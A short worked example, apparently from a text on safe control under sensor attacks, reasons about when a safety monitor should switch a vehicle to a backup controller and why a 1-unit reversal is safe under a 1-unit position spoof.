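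Suppose an attacker can shift the vehicle's position reading by up to 1 unit, and the monitor reads 7. The vehicle may be at 6, where it should stay, or at 8, where it should reverse. The cautious rule is to switch to the backup whenever any position consistent with the reading requires it. But if the backup reverses by 2 units, it moves a vehicle at 8 into the target and a vehicle at 6 out of it. Reversing by 1 unit is safe in both cases, because the vehicle ends up at 5 or 7, which are both in the target.
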